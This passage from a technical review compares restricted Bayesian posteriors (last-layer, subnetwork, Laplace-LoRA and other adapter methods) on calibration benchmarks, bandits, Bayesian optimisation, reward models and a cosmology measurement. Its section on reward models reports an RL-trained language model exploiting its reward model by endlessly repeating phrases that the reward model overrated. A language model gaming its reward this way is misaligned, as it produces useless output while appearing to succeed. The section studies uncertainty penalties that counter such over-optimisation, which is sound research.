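| RxRx1 | 1,139 genetic treatments of cells, new experimental batches | Overconfident, and less accurate than the other methods |

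The loss of accuracy is unexpected, because a last-layer posterior is centred on the trained weights and needs no linearisation. Seligmann and colleagues suspected a fundamental failure of the approximation, since drawing more samples raised the accuracy only a little. The cause may be unequal variance between the logits. If a class has few training images, the data constrain its weights weakly, and in some samples its logit overtakes that of the right class. The averaged probabilities can then favour a different class from the one that the trained weights pick. Near-ties are common with 1,139 classes and a low overall accuracy. Unequal variance would not explain why *Laplace Redux*, which also used a DenseNet-121 on the FMoW data, reported good results there. The two studies also used different scores, with Seligmann and colleagues using the region of the world on which the models did worst.

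Seligmann and colleagues also ran the only test in this group that compares predictions with an estimate of the exact Bayesian posterior. They used samples that other researchers had published from very long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and measured how far each method's probabilities were from the average over these samples on clean and corrupted images. The plain network was the furthest away, and last-layer Laplace was only slightly closer. SWAG, dropout and a variational method, which all put uncertainty on weights throughout the network, came closer than a deep ensemble did.

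This is evidence that a last-layer posterior captures little of the exact posterior's uncertainty. But the samples have been criticized because different runs disagree, and matching the exact posterior is a different aim from calibration.

### Laplace approximations inside an ensemble

A single Gaussian describes the weights near one trained network. An ensemble covers several separate solutions but treats each as exact. Combining them gives a mixture of Gaussians,

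$$q(\theta) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal N\bigl(\theta_k^*,\,H_k^{-1}\bigr),$$

where $\theta_k^*$ are the trained weights of network $k$. If that network gives a logit the mean $f_k(x)$ and the variance $s_k^2(x)$, the logit's variance under the mixture is

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k^2(x) + \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(f_k(x)-\bar f(x)\bigr)^2,$$

with $\bar f$ the average of the means. A plain ensemble has only the term on the right, the disagreement between networks. The Laplace approximations add the term on the left.

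Whether this addition helps depends on the size of the ensemble. Jordahn and colleagues trained 30 networks for each of five pairs of architecture and dataset, fitted a last-layer posterior to each network, and formed ensembles of up to 20 members. The table gives their results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the plain ensemble before the slash and the ensemble of Laplace approximations after it.

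| Networks | CIFAR-10, NLL | CIFAR-100, NLL | CIFAR-100, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.222 / 0.208 | 1.022 / 0.997 | 0.066 / 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.175 / 0.171 | 0.885 / 0.884 | 0.019 / 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.151 / 0.154 | 0.799 / 0.813 | 0.034 / 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.143 / 0.149 | 0.770 / 0.792 | 0.044 / 0.077 |
| 20 | 0.139 / 0.146 | 0.755 / 0.779 | 0.049 / 0.082 |

For one network, the last-layer posterior lowers both measures. With two networks it barely improves the NLL, and from five networks on it makes the ensemble worse. Jordahn and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the networks' normalisation layers with the more common batch normalisation. On a set of film-review sentences, the posterior had almost no effect at any ensemble size. On a molecular regression task, it helped a single network but made no difference to an ensemble of 20.

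The reversal on CIFAR-100 arises largely because an ensemble's average confidence cannot exceed that of its members. The probability an ensemble gives its chosen class is the average of its members' probabilities for that class, and no member gives a class more than its own top probability. With the last-layer posterior, a single network is right on 73.5% of the images and an ensemble of 20 is right on 79.2%. If the single network's confidence also averages 73.5%, the ensemble's averages at most that, so the ensemble's ECE must be at least 0.057. The measured value is 0.082. Plain networks are overconfident, so averaging them removes excess confidence that the Laplace approximation would otherwise have removed.

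The iWildCam results fit this account. Last-layer Laplace was the best-calibrated single-network method there, and Seligmann and colleagues found that an ensemble of Laplace approximations was the most underconfident of the ensembles.

Tuning the prior for each network separately makes the members calibrated but the ensemble too cautious, so the natural remedy is to tune it for the ensemble as a whole. Jordahn and colleagues tried a crude version by multiplying all the covariance matrices by a common factor between 0.001 and 1. For the last-layer posteriors, shrinking the covariance always improved the log-likelihood, and the smallest factor leaves practically the plain ensemble. They ruled out too few samples as an explanation because the results no longer changed beyond 200 samples. They also ruled out poorly chosen weights for the ensemble members, because weights fitted on validation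 data were almost exactly equal.

Ensembles of 10 and 20 networks with a Gaussian around each member still had a slightly higher AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution inputs than plain ensembles, but a worse likelihood on in-distribution data. The best kind of Gaussian depended on the dataset and the network.

Jordahn and colleagues recommend adding networks, unless the user lacks the memory for several, in which case they recommend a last-layer posterior. On CIFAR-100, a second network lowers the NLL by 0.137, while a last-layer posterior lowers it by 0.025. The second network also raises accuracy from 73.6% to 76.1%, but it doubles the storage and the compute for training and prediction.

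## Language models with posteriors over adapter weights

The last layer of an image classifier is a convenient place for a posterior because it is small, which Daxberger and colleagues give as the reason the last-layer method is efficient. In a language model, the last layer maps the final hidden vector to one logit per vocabulary item. Its size therefore grows linearly with the vocabulary, as Iyer (2016) notes in *A Factorized Recurrent Neural Network based architecture*, but the KFAC factor for its outputs grows with the square of the vocabulary size.

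Meta's Llama 2 7B (2023) has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 numbers. Its output matrix has 131 million weights, about 2% of the model. KFAC's input factor for this layer takes 67 MB, but the output factor takes 4.1 GB and has nearly eight times as many entries as the layer has weights. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so the output factor would take 92 GB even for the version with 0.6 billion weights. The covariance between the logits is as large as the output factor, and generating free text requires computing a new one for every token.

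The size problem disappears if the model only chooses between, say, the tokens A, B, C and D, because the loss then depends on only four rows of the output matrix. But the last layer is still an odd choice after fine-tuning, which usually changes weights throughout the network and may leave the output matrix untouched.

### Adapters as the subset

Most people who adapt a large language model to a task don't retrain all of its weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps each pretrained matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

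$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $W_0$ and rank 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows. Together they have 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. Adapters on the query and value matrices of all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B and on its output layer have about 4.5 million weights in total.

The LoRA adapter weights are a natural subset for a posterior. Fine-tuning changes only these weights and keeps the pretrained ones constant, so a Gaussian over the adapters covers every weight that the fine-tuning data influenced. Subnetwork methods need a rule for choosing weights, and they treat the rest as exact even though training changed them too. A full covariance is still too large to store, since it would take about 80 TB for 4.5 million weights.

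### Laplace-LoRA step by step

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, fitted a Laplace approximation to the adapters and called the method Laplace-LoRA. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the adapters in the ordinary way. For multiple-choice questions, the loss uses the logits of the answer tokens.
2. Run the training questions through the model and accumulate KFAC factors, treating $A$ and $B$ as two separate linear layers.
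3. Choose the prior precision $\lambda$, by marginal likelihood on the training set or by NLL on validation data.
4. For a new question, compute the gradient of each answer option's logit with respect to the adapter weights, and use the linearised model to get a Gaussian over the logits.

The difficulty in step 2 is memory. Each thin matrix has a small KFAC factor, 8 by 8, and a large one, 4,096 by 4,096, which is as big as the pretrained matrix itself. The large factors for all the query and value adapters would take 8.6 GB, so Yang and colleagues never build them. They keep a matrix $U$ with 4,096 rows and $k$ columns, append each new activation or gradient vector as an extra column, take a singular value decomposition, and keep the $k$ leading components. With $k=10$, the large factors take 21 MB. The same method works for the output layer's adapter, whose large factor would otherwise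 have a row for every vocabulary item.

If $RR^\top$ is the small factor, the curvature of one thin matrix with $d$ rows or columns on its long side is

$$H \approx RR^\top\otimes UU^\top + \lambda I,$$

and the Woodbury identity gives its inverse as

$$H^{-1} = \frac1\lambda I - \frac1{\lambda^2}(R\otimes U)\,M^{-1}(R\otimes U)^\top, \qquad M = I + \frac1\lambda\,R^\top R\otimes U^\top U.$$

For rank-8 adapters and $k=10$, $M$ is only 80 by 80. The determinant of $H$ in the marginal likelihood can also be computed from $M$, since $\log\det H = 8d\log\lambda + \log\det M$. Dropping components of the large factor removes curvature, so at a fixed $\lambda$ it can only widen the posterior, whereas fixing weights narrows it.

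Yang and colleagues trained without weight decay, so the weights they call the MAP estimate are maximum-likelihood weights, and the prior enters only in step 3. That step matters even more than usual because training provides no guide to a sensible $\lambda$.

For prediction, they sample logits from the Gaussian, apply the softmax to each sample and average the probabilities. In their tests this did better overall than the probit formula, which ignores covariances between logits. Suppose two answers have logits 2 apart, each with variance 10, and a correlation of 0.9. The difference between the logits then has a variance of only 2, so the confidence should fall from 0.88 to about 0.82, but the multiclass probit formula lowers it to 0.71. Strong correlations are likely because answer options share nearly all of the network. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) adopted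 the same sampling procedure for its own Laplace approximation.

### Early results on Llama 2

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on six question-answering datasets, each with 640 to about 9,400 training examples. They compared a posterior over all the adapters with one over the output layer's adapter alone. The table shows results averaged over the six datasets.

| Prior chosen by | Measure | Plain fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | Output-layer adapter | All adapters |
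|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | NLL | 1.76 | – | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Validation data | NLL | 1.42 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Validation data | ECE | 0.180 | 0.064 | 0.054 | 0.048 |

When the prior is set by marginal likelihood, a posterior over only the output layer seems to do worse than one over all the adapters, and on three of the six datasets it hardly improved on plain fine-tuning. With a prior tuned on validation data, most of the gap disappears, and temperature scaling does about as well as the output-layer posterior. The two sets of results come from different checkpoints, and the networks in the validation-tuned set were trained on only 80% of the data, but that would not explain why the gap shrank so much. The marginal likelihood favors a prior width that makes the trained weights plausible. Unlike the validation loss, it does not reward widening the prior on one adapter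 to make up for the variance missing from the others.

Accuracy barely changed in either setting. Yang and colleagues also tried posteriors over 8, 16 and 24 of the 32 layers and found no conclusive trend, though using more than 8 usually improved the NLL. A diagonal approximation gave no consistent gains. On Mistral 7B, the posterior over all adapters had the best NLL on every dataset and the best ECE on three of the six.

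Fitting the posterior added 1–5% to the memory that fine-tuning used. For the smallest dataset, total memory rose from 8.34 to 8.43 GB. Running time rose by about 10%, but this included accumulating the factors ten times, and a user needs to accumulate them only once.

### Newer adapters and a harder benchmark

Several competing methods have appeared since. *BLoB* (2024) learns a mean and a variance for every weight in $A$ during fine-tuning, using a variational objective. ScalaBL learns a Gaussian over only $r$ numbers per adapter, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024), or TFB, adds Gaussian noise with a single global scale to a trained adapter, and searches for the largest scale that leaves the loss on a reference dataset almost unchanged.

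Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared these methods with Laplace-LoRA, temperature scaling and an ensemble of ten adapters. Samplawski also led the work on ScalaBL. The table gives ECE and NLL, averaged over four seeds, for Qwen3 8B on ARC-Challenge (science questions) and Winogrande (fill-in-the-blank sentences with two options).

| Method | ARC-Challenge, 1,119 training examples | Winogrande, 640 training examples | Winogrande, 10,234 training examples |
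|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | 0.079 / 0.833 | 0.227 / 2.614 | 0.053 / 0.362 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.028 / 0.277 | 0.126 / 0.583 | 0.058 / 0.369 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.429 / 0.853 | 0.189 / 0.605 | 0.023 / 0.338 |
| BLoB | 0.030 / 0.258 | 0.108 / 0.613 | 0.035 / 0.356 |
| ScalaBL | 0.036 / 0.264 | 0.125 / 0.648 | 0.023 / 0.390 |
| TFB | 0.065 / 0.578 | 0.199 / 1.867 | 0.041 / 0.361 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.065 / 0.640 | 0.198 / 1.803 | 0.052 / 0.358 |

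Laplace-LoRA has the best NLL on the largest Winogrande set but by far the worst calibration on ARC-Challenge. It answers 88% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, so its ECE of 0.429 must come mainly from underconfidence, and its confidence is around 45%.

The prior is the likely cause. Every run took 5,000 steps with four examples each, or about 18 passes over ARC-Challenge and only two over the largest Winogrande set. After 18 passes a model fits its training questions almost perfectly, so $\lambda$ largely sets the variance. As model size increases from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the ECE of Laplace-LoRA on ARC-Challenge also rises from 0.057 to 0.457, while that of the plain adapter falls from 0.363 to 0.057. Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's hyperparameters from its original implementation and describe no validation tuning of $\lambda$. Such tuning had greatly helped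 the output-layer posterior on Llama 2, so a tuned version might do much better. The early success may also be partly due to the weaker model, since a posterior that pulls confidence towards 65% looks well calibrated when accuracy is 67%.

Temperature scaling also had an advantage on Winogrande, because it needs labelled validation data and Samplawski and colleagues gave it 30,164 examples, 47 times as many as the smaller training set in the table. Anyone with that many labels would probably train on them. On ARC-Challenge, though, it matched the best Bayesian methods with 299 validation examples.

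Samplawski and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling is the simpler way to get a calibrated classifier, and that BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL are the most promising Bayesian methods. They call Laplace-LoRA inconsistent and limited by its memory demands. The 1–5% overhead that Yang and colleagues measured is compatible with this because it was for fitting. At prediction time, Laplace-LoRA linearises the model and needs a gradient for every answer option, while the others need only forward passes. The sampling methods ran the model ten times per question. Laplace-LoRA doesn't, but it was still slower than the plain adapter.

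Bayesian adapters helped most when training data were scarce. On the largest Winogrande set, all the methods, including the plain adapter, performed about the same.

The Laplace method still compares well on Llama 2 7B. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that it had the lowest average ECE of the methods tested, 0.048 against 0.050 for the paper's own method, but that its accuracy was 1.8 percentage points lower. Comparisons on that model may overstate how well the Laplace method performs, for the reason given above.

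Another option is to shrink the subset until a full covariance fits in memory. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) write the update as $ARB$, where $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices, by default from a singular value decomposition of the pretrained weights, and only the small $r\times r$ matrix $R$ is trainable. They fit either a Laplace or a SWAG posterior to $R$. With $r=8$ and 64 adapted matrices, the full covariance of the 4,096 uncertain weights would take 67 MB. Dubovik and colleagues find that a rank-2 covariance is often enough in these coordinates. The drawback is that fine-tuning can move the weights only within the fixed subspace.

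### Questions from other subjects

Yang and colleagues also tested the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, on four subjects from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. With the prior set by marginal likelihood, the posterior over all adapters lowered the ECE from 0.342 to 0.158 on computer science and from 0.352 to 0.247 on law. The output-layer posterior had little effect on ECE.

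These probabilities were still poor. The posterior over all adapters had an NLL of 1.58 on engineering, 1.74 on law and 1.50 on health, all worse than the 1.39 from giving each of four options a probability of 25%. After validation tuning, the smaller posterior was better calibrated on all four subjects, most clearly on law (0.157 against 0.239). The published standard deviations for both posteriors on these subjects are zero, so the figures may come from single runs.

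The 2026 benchmark repeated this kind of test on five MMLU subjects. For Qwen3 8B, Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE of all nine methods on computer science, chemistry and physics. On physics it scored 0.121, against 0.169 for temperature scaling and 0.223 for BLoB. This is its best result in the benchmark, but temperature scaling had a lower NLL on all five subjects. Extra variance that makes a model underconfident on familiar questions can make it better calibrated on harder ones, where its accuracy is lower. With the 14-billion-weight model, Laplace-LoRA had an ECE of 0.152 on OpenBookQA itself, against 0.046 for the plain adapter, and it lost most of its lead on other subjects.

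### Long answers and the frozen model

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that the model answers with a single token, and some of them are poor tests even of single-token answers. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%. When fine-tuning improves accuracy so little, a posterior over the adapter mostly recalibrates answers that the base model could already give.

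The probability of a generated paragraph is a poor measure of whether its content is true, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), a systematic review, finds that existing metrics miss the meaning of longer outputs and that calibration methods need adapting to generation. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that linguistic variation complicates the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Studies such as *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) treat uncertainty in long outputs as a separate problem.

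Laplace-LoRA would also be hard to run on such text. It needs four gradients per question when there are four answer options, but it would need 32,000 per token with the whole vocabulary of Llama 2. Drawing fresh logits for each token would be wrong, because the same weights should apply to the whole passage. Sampling the adapter weights once per passage avoids both problems, but it gives up the linearised prediction that the method depends on.

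The posterior also leaves out uncertainty about the pretrained weights. If the base model learned a false statement about law in pretraining, fine-tuning data about elementary science will not bear on the error. Variation in the adapters can still change the answer, but to first order a rank-8 adapter can move a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in only 0.4% of its possible directions. A posterior over every weight, like the one Wilson and colleagues sampled for the much smaller GPT-2, would include the missing directions. It would not solve the problem by itself, because the person doing the fine-tuning usually lacks access to the pretraining data that constrain those weights.

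## Tests in which the uncertainty guides a decision

Calibration scores evaluate predictions one at a time, and ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally. In a decision, one of these errors can do much more harm than the other. For example, a program may choose repeatedly among several options and observe the reward only of the option it takes. If its variance for an untried option is too small, it may never take that option and never collect the data that would correct the error. If the variance is too large, it wastes some trials on poor options but learns from each of them. A restricted posterior has at most the variance of the full posterior at the same prior precision, so it should err toward too little variance, the more harmful error here.

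### The wheel bandit

In each round of a contextual bandit, an agent sees some information, called the context, picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a noisy reward. Its regret is the expected reward of the best arm minus that of the arm it picked, summed over all rounds.

*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (2018) introduced the wheel bandit, in which the parameter $\delta$ sets how much exploration the task needs. The context is a random point in a disk of radius 1. One of the five arms always gives the same modest reward. Each of the other four is assigned its own quadrant of the disk and gives a large reward only if the point lies in that quadrant and more than $\delta$ from the centre. A large reward is available in a fraction $1-\delta^2$ of the rounds.

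The agents below use Thompson sampling:

1. For each arm, draw a reward at random from the predictive distribution.
2. Take the arm with the highest draw.
3. Add the observed reward to the data, and update the network and its posterior at regular intervals.

An arm with an uncertain reward sometimes gets the highest draw, and the agent then tries it even if another arm has a higher predicted reward.

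Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues ran 16,000 rounds with a network of two hidden layers of 100 units each. The table gives regret as a percentage of the regret of an agent that chooses at random. They averaged their own results over ten seeds and took the results for the variational last layer from Harrison and colleagues' paper.

| $\delta$ | Rounds with a large reward | Plain last layer | Rich-BLL | Variational last layer |
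|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 1.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5.30 | 2.60 | 2.54 |
| 0.95 | 9.75% | 12.10 | 4.70 | 4.82 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 55.80 | 21.80 | 24.44 |

The plain last layer has 2.0 to 2.6 times the regret of Rich-BLL at every difficulty. The variational last layer does about as well as Rich-BLL.

Raha and colleagues ran a network of the same shape, with 11,001 weights, for the same number of rounds and averaged the results over 25 seeds. In their version, the large reward is 50, every other reward averages 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. They fixed the prior precision at 1 for every method.

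| Uncertain weights | Regret at $\delta=0.95$ | Regret at $\delta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43,299 | 50,082 |
| Last layer (101) | 30,266 | 26,746 |
| Smallest curvature, 100 | 47,185 | 60,640 |
| Smallest curvature, 500 | 33,796 | 48,953 |
| Nearest the output, 500 | 30,556 | 32,132 |
| Gradient-Laplace, 100 | 38,177 | 20,748 |
| Gradient-Laplace, 500 | 8,212 | 7,655 |
| Greedy-Laplace, 100 | 21,569 | 27,527 |
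| Greedy-Laplace, 500 | 8,617 | 7,732 |

In this version, a mistake reduces the reward by 49, and only when a large reward is available. At $\delta=0.95$, a large reward is available in about 1,560 rounds. The last-layer agent misses roughly 620 of these rewards, and Gradient-Laplace with 500 weights misses about 170. Using the 500 weights nearest the output does no better than using the last layer, so the number of weights alone does not explain the improvement.

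The results for 100 weights are much less clear. Gradient-Laplace does worse than the last layer at one difficulty and better at the other. At $\delta=0.95$, the standard errors are between 5,900 and 7,600 for the last layer and every subset of 100 weights, compared with 355 for Gradient-Laplace with 500 weights. Luck at the start probably accounts for much of the spread. Each run begins with three random trials of each arm, and there is only about a one in four chance that any of them finds a large reward. An agent that explores too little may then go thousands of rounds without finding one.

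Both studies conclude that the plain last layer explores too little and attribute this to its underestimated variance, but they differ widely on how badly it does. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 61,000 in Raha and colleagues' task at $\delta=0.95$, so their last layer has about 49% of the random agent's regret, against 12% in Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' study. Even Raha and colleagues' best subset, at 13%, does slightly worse than the plain last layer in the other study. The reported networks, warm starts and update schedules match, so details that neither study varied, such as the initialisation of the network, apparently matter more than the choice of posterior.

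A last-layer approximation may explore too little because its predictive variance becomes small. On inputs like those already seen, the average variance is at most $\tau^2S/N$, where $S=101$ is the number of uncertain weights. With noise $\tau=0.01$ and $N=1{,}000$ rounds, the typical standard deviation is at most about 0.003, however wide the prior. The agent would then try an outer arm only where that arm's predicted reward nearly equals the best alternative's. An untried arm near the rim would keep a larger variance if its features differed from those of earlier inputs, but training on 1,000 rewards of about 1 does not encourage such a difference.

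The same limit applies to Rich-BLL, since it only changes the prior on the last layer. Its advantage must therefore come from inputs unlike most of the data, where the prior still matters. A plain last layer with a wider prior might have closed part of the gap, but neither study describes tuning it. Neither study ran the full posterior, although its covariance for 11,001 weights would take only 484 MB. The wheel bandit results therefore rank the restricted posteriors against each other but do not measure how much the restriction itself reduces performance.

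### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation looks for the best value of a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate, such as the yield of a chemical reaction. A surrogate model uses the evaluations so far to predict the function's value at new inputs, with a variance for each prediction. An acquisition function combines the two into a score, and the program next evaluates the input with the highest score. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process with a standard kernel.

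In *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) used linearised Laplace as the surrogate model on two standard two-dimensional test functions and on a search for a particular handwritten digit in the space of 784-pixel images. Starting from 20 random points, linearised Laplace matched or beat a Gaussian process on all three problems. On the digits, the Gaussian process did no better than random search. They attribute the gain to the network's accurate predictions, so the experiment supports neural networks as predictors more than it supports the Laplace variance.

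They also describe a failure that no choice of weights can repair. It comes from the linear growth of a ReLU network's output and standard deviation far from the data. Consider the upper confidence bound, a common acquisition function for maximisation:

$$\alpha(x) = f(x,\theta^*) + \beta\, s(x).$$

Along a direction in which the network's output rises, both the mean and the uncertainty term grow without limit, so the next evaluation is placed as far away as the search space allows. In classification the growing variance limits the confidence, but in regression nothing offsets the growing mean. Setting $\beta$ to zero would not help, because the mean would still grow without limit. Kristiadi and colleagues recommend setting bounds on the search and spreading the initial points at random within them. This reduces the problem but does not remove it.

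An appendix to the same paper directly tests a last-layer posterior on joint predictions. An agent that plans several trials needs to know whether its errors at two inputs are correlated, and a score for single predictions does not measure that. The test uses seven small two-class problems with known true probabilities, and the score is the divergence from the truth, scaled so that a uniform guess gets 1. The plain network scored 0.39 and an ensemble 0.38. Last-layer Laplace with a full covariance, tuned by marginal likelihood, scored 0.64, and a KFAC posterior over all the weights scored 0.57. All four had the same accuracy. Kristiadi and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it. Most of their tests used the probit formula, which gives a probability for one input at a time and so discards the posterior's correlations between inputs, but other approximations gave comparable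 results.

### Better predictions or better variances

*A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) compared a much wider range of surrogates on synthetic functions and six practical problems, including pest control and mobile-phone coverage. No surrogate was best overall. Linearised Laplace matched the best methods on some problems but never came near the maximum on others, and it did poorly on the single-objective synthetic functions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the most successful way to handle uncertainty over all the weights. Deep ensembles did surprisingly badly, probably because there were so few data points.

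The closest equivalent to a last-layer posterior in Li and colleagues' study is deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on a network's features and trains the two together. They call it relatively competitive and suggest that uncertainty over all the weights may be unnecessary. But it is one of the weaker methods in their ranking across all experiments, so the suggestion is based on a few problems where it did well.

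In one comparison of surrogates, hybrids took the prediction from one model and the variance from another. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and infinitely wide networks often had the better predictions, and Gaussian processes the better variances. Few other decision tests separate the effect of the prediction from that of the variance. Each agent trains on the data it has chosen, so after some rounds two agents with different posteriors also have different networks. A difference in regret may then come from the features, the variance, or both.

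For molecules, the surrogate can be a language model that reads a molecule as text. *A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery* (2024) compares using a pretrained model's last-layer features as they are with fine-tuning adapters with approximate Bayesian inference, on eight chemistry problems. The program chooses from a fixed list of molecules, so its inputs cannot grow without bound as they can in the regression example.

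The posterior in this line of work covers the adapters and the regression head. *Informing Acquisition Functions via Foundation Models for Molecular Discovery* (2025) uses copied settings for its Laplace baseline, with separate learning rates for the adapters and head, both ten times higher for one dataset. It trains the two jointly for 50 epochs, trains the head alone for another 100, and takes 200 steps to tune a prior precision for each layer. With this many settings, a comparison of surrogates also depends on how well each was tuned.

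*Fine-tuning LLMs with variational Bayesian last layer for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization* (2025) puts the uncertainty in the last layer, a regression head, and treats the adapters as exact. One advantage for optimisation is that each new measurement updates the head's posterior in closed form, using on the order of $r^2$ operations for $r$ features. A posterior over adapters has no such update, because its Jacobians change whenever the adapters do.

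### Penalising uncertain rewards

Developers who train a language model on human preferences cannot have people rate every response, so they train a reward model, a network that scores responses, on pairs in which a person has marked the better one. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead trains the language model to get higher scores. Both methods also favour responses that the reward model overrates, a problem known as over-optimisation or reward hacking.

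*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of a reward model overrating a bad answer. After long reinforcement learning, a language model answered a question about charitable companies by endlessly repeating phrases such as "ensure compliance and ensure quality". The reward model scored this answer at 7.1, while a larger model that stood in for human judgement scored it at −0.9.

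Their remedy is to fit Laplace-LoRA to the reward model and subtract a penalty from each score. If a response has score $r$ and posterior variance $s^2$, the program ranks it by

$$r - k\,s \qquad\text{or}\qquad r - k\,s^2,$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the experiment, the reward model had 70 million weights, the language model 1.4 billion and the stand-in for human judgement, called the gold model, 7 billion. The gold model labelled the training pairs and judged the results. Yang and colleagues drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which let them estimate the outcome for a wide range of $n$.

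Without a penalty, the average gold score rose with $n$ and then fell when $n$ was large, a pattern called over-optimisation. Adding either a variance or a standard-deviation penalty to a single reward model gave clearly better gold scores. An ensemble of reward models did much better than a single one, and an ensemble with Laplace penalties did better still. The variance penalty was perhaps slightly better than the standard-deviation penalty, which deteriorated more at larger $k$.

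A plausible reason for this difference is that preferences between pairs determine only differences between scores, so the data give no information about an offset that raises all the scores for a prompt together. Suppose uncertainty about the offset adds 4 to every variance, and two responses have total variances of 4 and 5. The variance penalty still separates them by $k$, but the standard-deviation penalty separates them by only $0.24k$, and this separation shrinks further as the offset's variance grows.

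Unlike in Thompson sampling, if every variance is too small by the same factor, a larger $k$ makes up for it, so best-of-$n$ depends only on which responses have the larger variance. The experiment did not compare the adapters with the last layer or with all the weights, but Yang and colleagues cite work in which ensembles of adapters helped about as much as ensembles of whole reward models, while ensembles of last layers helped little. They also conclude that the benefit extends to reinforcement learning, but they report experiments only on best-of-$n$ sampling.

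*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) puts a last-layer posterior on the head of a reward model built on a frozen language model, and uses the variance to decide which pairs to show to human raters. The head has about 512 weights, so the covariance would take about 1 MB. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies an uncertainty penalty to best-of-$n$ sampling and treats the choice of uncertainty estimate as the open question. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) replaces the posterior over weights with one over the reward, which the model infers from a few examples in its prompt.

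*RewardUQ* (2026) compared uncertainty-aware reward models under one evaluation procedure and found that the best method depended on the case. It left out reinforcement learning because the effects of that training would be hard to separate from the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Without that training, such a benchmark does not test the decisions that the uncertainty would guide, so it cannot show whether a better uncertainty score leads to better responses.

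### An error bar for a cosmological measurement

A scientific measurement needs an error bar because other researchers will combine it with their own results, weighting each by its stated precision. *Machine Learning-Driven Analysis of kSZ Maps to Predict CMB Optical Depth τ* (Farhadi Khouzani, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) used a Laplace approximation to provide an error bar for the optical depth $\tau$ of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. The optical depth measures how much of this radiation scattered off electrons that the first stars and galaxies had freed from hydrogen. Where that gas was moving, the scattering also left small changes in temperature, and the aim is to estimate $\tau$ from a map of them.

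They simulated 1,000 such maps, used 700 for training, and held out 150 for testing. An image transformer turned each map into 768 features, and a small network with three hidden layers estimated $\tau$ from these features. The posterior covers the small network, which has about 136,000 weights, calculated from its layer sizes. This is more than the last layer but less than the whole network.

The typical error on the test maps was 0.0015, much less than the 0.007 uncertainty in the Planck satellite's estimate, but the simulated maps had no instrument noise or foreground light. To check the error bars, Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues divided each squared error by its predicted variance and added up the results. By their criterion, the sum should be close to 150, the number of test maps. It was 59 for the posterior fitted after training and 42 for a version that tuned the weights and the prior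 together by marginal likelihood.

They nevertheless describe the error estimates as well calibrated, without reporting how many intervals contained the true value. The sums imply that the error bars were about 1.6 and 1.9 times too wide. If the errors were Gaussian, intervals of one standard deviation would contain the true value about 89% and 94% of the time instead of 68%. Anyone combining the first version's estimates with other data would give them about 40% of the correct weight. The theorem on underestimated variance does not rule out such an excess, which can come from the values chosen for the prior and the noise. Using the 150 validation maps to rescale the error bars would probably have removed most of the excess.

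Rescaling would not help with a map from outside the simulated range. The simulations cover values of $\tau$ from 0.048 to 0.069, and the Planck estimate is 0.054 ± 0.007. Treating that estimate as Gaussian gives a probability of about one in five that the true value lies below the simulated range.

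## Known failures and their remedies

Some failures of restricted posteriors come from the Laplace approximation itself and also affect a posterior over all the weights. Others arise only because the excluded weights are held fixed. Adding weights to the posterior can help with the second kind of failure, but may make the first kind worse.

### A prior precision that validation data cannot settle

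Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, fitted KFAC posteriors to ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They varied only the method for choosing the prior precision $\lambda$, so every version made the same mean predictions. For networks with batch normalisation, the test NLL ranged from 0.109 to 0.570 depending on the method.

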